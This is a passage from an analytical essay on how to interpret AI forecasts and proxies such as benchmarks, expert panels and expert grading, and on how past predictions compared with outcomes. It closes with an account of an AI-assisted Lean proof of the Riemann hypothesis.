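The effect of thinking about particular jobs may not be limited to researchers. A newer survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), reports that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers, but over half of the staff, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The public's answers are consistent, because AI could make a single great discovery without being able to do most of a nurse's job. But they show that a forecast of "powerful AI" depends a lot on whether people picture a spectacular feat or their own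 working day. The gap between the two groups is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's staff know the technology well but have also chosen to work for a company that expects it to advance quickly.

### AGI by checklist, by vote and without a definition

Forecasting sites try to avoid vague wording by publishing resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether a forecast came true. One early question on the site Metaculus defined AGI as a single system that could do all of the following:

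- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind required for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd problems, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
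- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also had to be unified enough to explain its answers on the exam or report on its progress in the game. A typical college graduate could meet all four criteria without being able to run a laboratory or manage a company, abilities that are closer to what most people mean by AGI. The rules would also disqualify a model that could do a scientist's whole job if its developer had included ten old SAT exams in the training data. Nobody knows how many forecasters read these rules and how many predicted the arrival of AGI as they understood it, so the site's combined date could mix forecasts of two different events.

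A prediction is even harder to score when it leaves out the definition. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. The report's policy is to score a prediction with several conditions on all of them, but this one states none. Benaich could count almost any strong model as a success, and a critic could disagree.

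*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a third approach, which is to let experts vote. The panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry specialists and policy researchers each month. It also surveys 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

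The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers on AGI from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

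Panellists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that is wrong, because the date assumes that AGI arrives at all before 2100. For someone who gave exactly the median answers, the chance by 2050 is:

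0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the date is around 2057. This figure is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

This is a very broad outcome definition. A system that took over all of AI research would not count if it were only average at tax law. The same panel's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, two decades before the median date for AGI. The 2050 date is therefore unsuitable as a forecast for automated AI research. A footnote in the institute's announcement confusingly describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, which in a profession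 of 1,000 people is roughly the hundredth-best person.

The vote makes it possible in principle to settle the question without data on how a system compares with professionals at 90% of the tasks in every office job, which no one has. For a 2022 tournament, the institute used an even simpler rule, asking forecasters whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. A majority of experts is a better judge than one philosopher, but the forecast depends on how those experts will read the definition as well as on what AI can do. A panellist who thinks the others will be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date. Since the institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, the vote is hypothetical for most of the period.

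A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In 2025 a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. According to the panel's white paper, about half the spread in its forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Professional background explains little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, such as economists and computer scientists, only 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

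### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The panel's first survey, in 2025, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

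The experts had instead been asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A share of votes is different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that one person could honestly give several different answers. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and, to keep things simple, only two scenarios are possible. The panellist believes that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will win the vote, and that if it isn't, "rapid" still has a 20% chance of winning. The chance that "rapid" wins is then:

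0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

For the share of votes, suppose the panellist expects "rapid" to get 85% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The best single answer is the average, 35%, if the institute penalises the square of the error, and the median, 20%, if it penalises the size of the error.

| What the panellist estimates | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
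| Chance that "rapid" will win the vote | 36% |
| Share choosing "rapid", with squared errors | 35% |
| Share choosing "rapid", with absolute errors | 20% |

The institute used squared errors, but few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The description of the scenarios was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave the share of votes they expected, so nobody can work out from the 23% how likely respondents thought rapid progress was.

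After the criticism, the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the question, arguing that a vote can be scored, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a team member, added that asking about the group helps when a stubborn panellist will call progress rapid whatever happens. This is reasonable, but as titotal replies, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. Titotal would ask for the plain probability as well as the vote, which seems clearly better because most readers want the plain probability and the vote can still be scored. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal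 agrees that the error doesn't overturn them.

Another critic objected that even the slow scenario required progress close to AGI. A member of the panel's team replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critic and these people were reading the same description, so much of their disagreement must have been about what existing systems could do or what would satisfy the description. More precise voting rules would not remove that kind of disagreement from the forecasts.

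### Comparing AI work with professional work

Grading seems easier because the expert can look at the finished work. A program can check whether a column of figures adds up, but not whether a legal memo gives good advice. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from OpenAI for this kind of work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

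For each task, a professional and a model both produce work such as a report or a spreadsheet. Another professional from the same field then compares the two without knowing which is which, and rates the model's version as better, as good or worse. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, the full set has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI released five per occupation publicly. On those 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 led in September 2025, with its work rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

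That figure is further from parity with professionals than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If a model and a professional were equally good and 20% of comparisons ended in a tie, each would win 40%, and the model would score 60%. The number of tasks alone also gives the figure a margin of error of about seven points either way. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores had been rising roughly in a straight line, but they can't rise past 100%. A model that narrowly beats the professional on every task gets the same score as one that does far better work.

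Later evidence depends heavily on the standard that graders apply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work. Both statements could be true, since a document can match an industry's standard and still fall short of what a particular employer needs. Hong's test covers only one organisation, but it is good evidence that a high index score doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

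Models can also score much lower on work that professionals judge than on exam questions. Surge AI, a company that sells human-made data and evaluations, had physicians, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other professionals write and grade 100 tasks based on long documents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on them, compared with 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that exams are not enough, and the tasks may be harder, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the graders. The gap is still a reason not to treat a score above 90% on exam questions as a measure of competence at office work.

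The choice of occupations also affects the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate, and its 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, biology and the automation of AI research. Their selection is better for a forecaster interested in AI research, while one interested in office work as a whole needs the wider range of GDPval.

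### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare automatic checks with expert judgement directly, because both can be applied to the same piece of code. A test runs the code and checks what it does. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project, decides whether to merge the code into the project's main version, where other people will have to understand and change it. METR found in 2025 that AI-written code that passed its tests was often not fit to merge.

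A forecaster who counts passed tests will overestimate how much finished work AI can deliver, because code that passes may still need repairs before it can be merged. How much this matters depends on how long the repairs take. If a maintainer can tidy up the code in ten minutes, the model has still saved most of a day's work, but if the design is wrong, the maintainer may have to start again. Both cases count as failures when reviewers record only whether the code is fit to merge, so they should also record how long the repairs would take.

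FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison Anthropic published in November. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro, which relies on tests, had already reached 80.3%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are faulty, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the effect of stricter grading. But a forecaster who wants to know when AI can maintain software without supervision should follow the FrontierCode score.

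### Agreement, polish and cost

Experts often disagree about the same piece of work. Even with a fixed list of questions, the specialists who reviewed benchmark papers for Bean and colleagues reached only moderate agreement. Disagreement of this kind has a predictable effect on comparisons between models and people. Suppose each grader picks the better of two pieces of work 80% of the time and there are no ties. If a model's work is better in a fraction w of cases, its measured win rate will be:

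0.80 × w + 0.20 × (1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.60 × w

If experts pick the wrong winner at random in 20% of comparisons, a model that is better 90% of the time will appear to win 74% of the time, and one that is better 10% of the time will appear to win 26%. These mistakes pull scores towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. They also make progress look slower, since a true gain of ten points shows up as six.

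Adding graders can reduce errors. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority decision will be right about 90% of the time. Extra graders don't help if they all make the same mistake, such as preferring work that looks professional. Gizmodo reports that Claude Opus 4.1 was especially strong on formatting and slide layout. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that the model's win rate was 48% for slide presentations but only 14% for plain text.

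The plain-text tasks differed from the slide tasks in more than presentation, and they may have been harder for models or easier for people, so the comparison doesn't establish that attractive slides concealed weak thinking. A fairer test would show graders the same content in a plain and a polished version. If the polished version got higher marks for its reasoning, the graders would be rewarding appearance. This wouldn't matter for some forecasts, because clients pay for good presentation too, but it would matter a great deal if someone used the grades as evidence that models can plan research.

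Small changes of wording can also affect grades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which people rated two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording, and the difference in ratings was statistically significant for one pair. Two pairs are far too few to estimate how common the problem is, and rating prompts differs from assessing professional work, but it would be sensible to check whether rewording changes graders' verdicts.

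Expert grading takes time and money. If three professionals each spent an hour on every one of GDPval's 220 public tasks, at an assumed $100 an hour, grading one model would cost $66,000. A program can rerun its tests on each new model for almost nothing. This difference in cost will grow as models take on longer projects, because someone has to read the result of a month's work before judging it. Developers can use a language model as the grader instead, but it may give higher scores to writing in its own style, and people still have to check its grades against experts' grades.

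### What a grader can see of reasoning

The expense of expert judgement is easiest to justify where a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. On FrontierMath, a model gets full marks for the right number even if its argument is wrong. A mathematician who reads the argument can spot a missing step, or see that a wrong answer came from one slip in an otherwise excellent approach. An expert can also judge whether a problem was worth working on, which no answer key covers. METR's staff made this kind of judgement when they found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

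Experts can tell whether a written argument is valid, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer, so their grades can't settle a dispute about reasoning as a process. They may also mark down a method because it is unfamiliar in their field. This risk grows as models improve, because experts may not be able to follow work more advanced than their own.

Reviewers' standards can also drift. A reviewer who has spent a year with strong models may expect more, so steady progress could look like stagnation. Researchers can test for this by mixing last year's work in with the new work, without saying which is which. If the old work gets lower grades than it did originally, the reviewers have become stricter, and a forecaster should correct for that before drawing a trend line.

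## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters who rely on a proxy can misjudge when models will reach it, or what will follow once they do. In the probability rule given earlier, these are errors in P(proxy reached) and P(outcome | proxy reached). Benchmark forecasts can often be checked within a year or two, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how well people predict proxies. There is much less evidence about how well they predict what follows, because most of the outcomes they care about are still in the future.

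### Two surprises in mathematics

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, as he describes in the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022). One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. The best score on 30 June 2022 was already 50.3%.

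The miss was this large because Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the last day that counted. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Minerva's score would have been a surprise on any date. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, had given only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

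The forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on a benchmark of images altered to fool the model. Forecasts for MATH improved the following year. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, fairly near the middle of both Steinhardt's forecast and the one on the site Metaculus. But the rules excluded calculators, and within about two months a version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3%. A forecast accurate under the rules would have been about 15 points too low for that model.

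In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what had happened by 2025. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
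|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

It is fairer to count the superforecasters' four errors as one large mistake, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

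The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. On the 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the program either. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, though, and a trend line predicts those well. A trend line through the MATH scores before Minerva would also have missed the jump.

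### Five benchmarks in 2025

The most detailed record covers a single year. In a survey that opened in late 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the survey's 421 forecasters. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, whose results sharply raised two of the starting scores.

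| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

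These are good forecasts for a field that changes so fast. The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 70% to 87% of those ranges did, depending on the benchmark.

The median FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the result, partly because individual errors cancelled out. People who answered before o3 mostly guessed too low, and those who answered after it mostly guessed somewhat too high, so the close match overstates how accurate the individual forecasts were. Epoch AI's analyst had expected a score clearly above 50%, and later attributed this mistake partly to reading too much into o3.

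Forecasters of SWE-bench Verified scores may have misjudged the benchmark more than the models. Many expected scores to approach 90%, where they thought the benchmark would saturate. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit implied a practical limit of about 84%. If that limit is right, no model, however capable, could have reached the median forecast of 88% without leaked answers.

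The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Some forecasters thought the tasks were hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well at hacking contests invites scrutiny. Because those forecasters were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do, their low forecasts aren't evidence that they thought the models were weak.

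Several results also depended on who had run the test, and on which version:

- **RE-Bench.** The final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Nobody had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better.
- **Cybench.** Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, and the 82% was Claude Opus 4.5's 32 correct answers out of 39, according to Planned Obsolescence. An earlier check, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, noted that o3 had no public Cybench result months after its announcement.
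- **OSWorld.** Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. The recorded result later rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

On Metaculus, 293 people made forecasts on the yes-or-no question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and the answer was no. It would also have been no if the best score had reached 84%, so we can learn very little from it about whose expectations about progress were accurate.

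### Accurate benchmark forecasts and inaccurate revenue forecasts

The same 421 people did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.) Only 57.7% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Eight people who answered the same question on Metaculus arrived at a similar forecast, $16.3 billion.

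Part of the error came from an old starting figure. The organisers gave the revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4. Applying this to the correct starting figure gives:

3.4 × $6.4 billion = $21.8 billion

About $6 billion of the $14 billion error therefore came from the old figure. The rest came from the growth forecast, since revenue actually multiplied by about 4.8.

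The forecasters underestimated what customers would pay for AI models, even though they knew roughly how well the models would do on benchmarks. Most scores came out close to the forecasts or moderately above them. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Only about 0.6% did, so no single correction, such as assuming that everything will happen faster, would have fixed both forecasts.

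The revenue result counts against the common view that people overestimate how useful AI will be in the short term. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will take over research, because a company can earn a lot from office assistants and programming tools that leave the hardest parts of research to people.

Forecasts of danger had mixed accuracy. OpenAI used to rate its models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, and the survey included a question on whether each rating would rise. The forecasters gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many had argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, but OpenAI's criteria also covered giving substantial help to people with only basic training. The fourth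 question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

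AI's contribution to research was behind the forecast, mainly because the group now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed. Starting from too high an estimate puts progress behind the forecast even if the predicted rate of improvement was right. The starting point is harder to measure here than for a benchmark, which has a published starting score, because researchers disagree about how much AI speeds up their work even while using it.

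The 65% also depends on how the group averages. It weighted each category of prediction equally because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For time horizons, the group was on pace with its original model but well behind the line on its published graph, which contained an error. Whether *AI 2027* is "on track" therefore depends on which of these comparisons is used.

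### What a year's accuracy says about the long run

So far, accuracy on short-term forecasts has not shown whom to trust about the next decade. Epoch AI compared respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group's forecasts for the five benchmarks had an average score of −0.014 and the second group's 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

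In a forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. We should expect this if long-term forecasts depend heavily on what benchmarks mean, as they do for Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil.

The survey also compared a narrow range of timelines. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half the participants expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and 90% by 2040, so about four in five of those with "longer" timelines still expected it in the 2030s. Almost nobody in the comparison believed, as Erdil does, that advanced AI was several decades away, so the near tie is little evidence for or against that view.

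Individual rankings also need careful interpretation. Ajeya Cotra of Planned Obsolescence came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to the next survey, reports that three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Those are strong results, but they cover only the staff who agreed to publish their names. A good rank can also come largely from having the right general level of optimism that year, because there were about ten questions and most depended on the same trend in AI.

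### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and, like the other forecasters, greatly underestimated revenue. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that estimate to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up.

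Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Planned Obsolescence called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra pointed out that, given precise enough instructions, models had already built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

METR's November update reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the January forecast and far below the March guess. This doesn't show which was better, because METR had switched to harder tasks by then, and Cotra had doubted in March that anyone would be able to measure the true figure. But the March correction relied partly on one very uncertain measurement, and forecasters had overreacted to a single striking model before, when o3 appeared.

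In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel described in the previous section predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported on 8 May, before the survey had closed, that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

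The experts allowed just over eight months for the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours. That is 1.18 doublings, or about seven months per doubling, which was METR's original trend from 2019 to early 2025. By January 2026, METR's figures for the period since 2024 already showed a doubling about every three months. The panellists may not have done this calculation, but their forecast matched the older, slower trend. This was an error in forecasting the proxy, and using a more recent trend line would have reduced it.

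The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In 2025 its median expert expected a score of 75% on the three easier tiers by 2030. In September 2026 a model scored 100% on the private part of the hardest tier, so models have almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers more than three years early.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 are a better guide to how far progress in one field carries over to another. They cover five fields, each with one task that Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them in August:

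| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
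| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

Cotra judged that models were reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video about on schedule. A forecaster who took the Olympiad result as a sign of general competence would have expected AI to plan weddings better than it did. The journal-paper milestone was harder to score because the task was vague. Models had found proofs for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the models could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves.

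In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Cotra did not automatically raise that number when AI reached milestones early, because the tasks had been chosen partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks favour AI. Being wrong about when models would solve Olympiad problems is a reason to revise forecasts about similar problems, but a weaker reason to revise forecasts about running a laboratory.

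### The Millennium Prize question

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, released in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and about a 20% chance by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

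A forecast that gives an event a 60% chance by 2040 isn't wrong just because the event happens. The 20% forecast for 2030 looks worse, but the question's rules make it hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A panel of five specialists would then have to agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

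Suppose an expert thought there was a 40% chance that AI would crack one of the problems in time for recognition by 2030, and a 50% chance that the Clay Institute would then act fast enough. The expert's forecast would be:

0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

Another expert might have given the same survey answers while being certain that the institute would act quickly and giving AI only a 20% chance. The proof shows that this second expert badly underestimated AI, but it was much less surprising to the first.

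Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave a 2% chance of a positive answer by 2027, because the two-year wait made that almost impossible. He will very probably be right, even though the proof arrived more than a year before that deadline. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that a solution might be about 18 months away. He suspected that the question's detailed conditions had lowered other people's forecasts.

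The Clay Institute hasn't awarded the prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports the institute's position that a computer's check is not enough and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems to have earned the prize, the institute took seven years from publication to announce that its conditions were met. A similar delay would make the answer to the panel's 2030 question "no", even though AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis four years earlier. Anyone who uses that answer to judge the panel should also check the date of the proof.

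Other forecasters were also surprised. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. Metaculus (2024) has a stricter question, which requires an AI system to solve a Millennium problem independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. The Riemann proof wouldn't meet those requirements because Alpöge guided the search.

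Yudkowsky draws a much larger conclusion from the proof, arguing that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. No resolved forecast has tested this claim about what the proxy implies. Testing it would have required asking the panel in 2025 how likely automated AI research would be by a certain date if AI helped to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. The panel forecast mathematics and AGI separately, so nobody can work out from its answers how much the proof should have changed the experts' minds.

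## Evidence from AI systems at work

Forecasters who distrust every theory of reasoning can look at what people have achieved with AI. A proof of an open problem counts as evidence whether or not the model that helped find it really reasons. If AI already does part of a company's research and the company's models improve faster as a result, the company is partway to automating AI research. But the model's contribution is mixed with those of skilled people, software that checks results, and a lot of computing power, so forecasters have to estimate how much each mattered.

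### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a standard estimate. He had been interested in the problem since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that he began in an easier setting, then moved the search to another where he thought he could combine two ideas. Alpöge chose where to look, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

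Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than people have ever written by hand. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

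No referee could get through that, but Lean's proof-checking software can. As Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, noted on the day of the announcement, experts still had to make sure that the theorem in the code was the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which volunteers finished in about a day:

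1. **The statement.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory itself is sound.

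Sutherland (2026), of MIT, adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code has 175,187 modules and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland used Claude to run the checks, but the verdicts came from the checking programs, not from Claude's opinion of the proof.

### Long arguments and new concepts

The proof shows that AI can sustain a long argument, at least where a computer can check the steps. If each of the 175,187 modules had a 99.99% chance of being right, errors were independent, and nobody checked anything, all of them would be right about once in 40 million attempts. Because Lean rejects bad steps as they appear, a model can be much less reliable than that and still finish. The proof is therefore weak evidence about long arguments in history or law, where nothing comparable checks the steps.

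Another project tested the ability to complete long work almost separately from originality. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify. A group that formed around Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been translating the proof into Lean since 2024. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. Wiles had already supplied the main ideas, so we can learn little from this success about whether models can form concepts, but it's impressive evidence that they can complete a very long piece of work.

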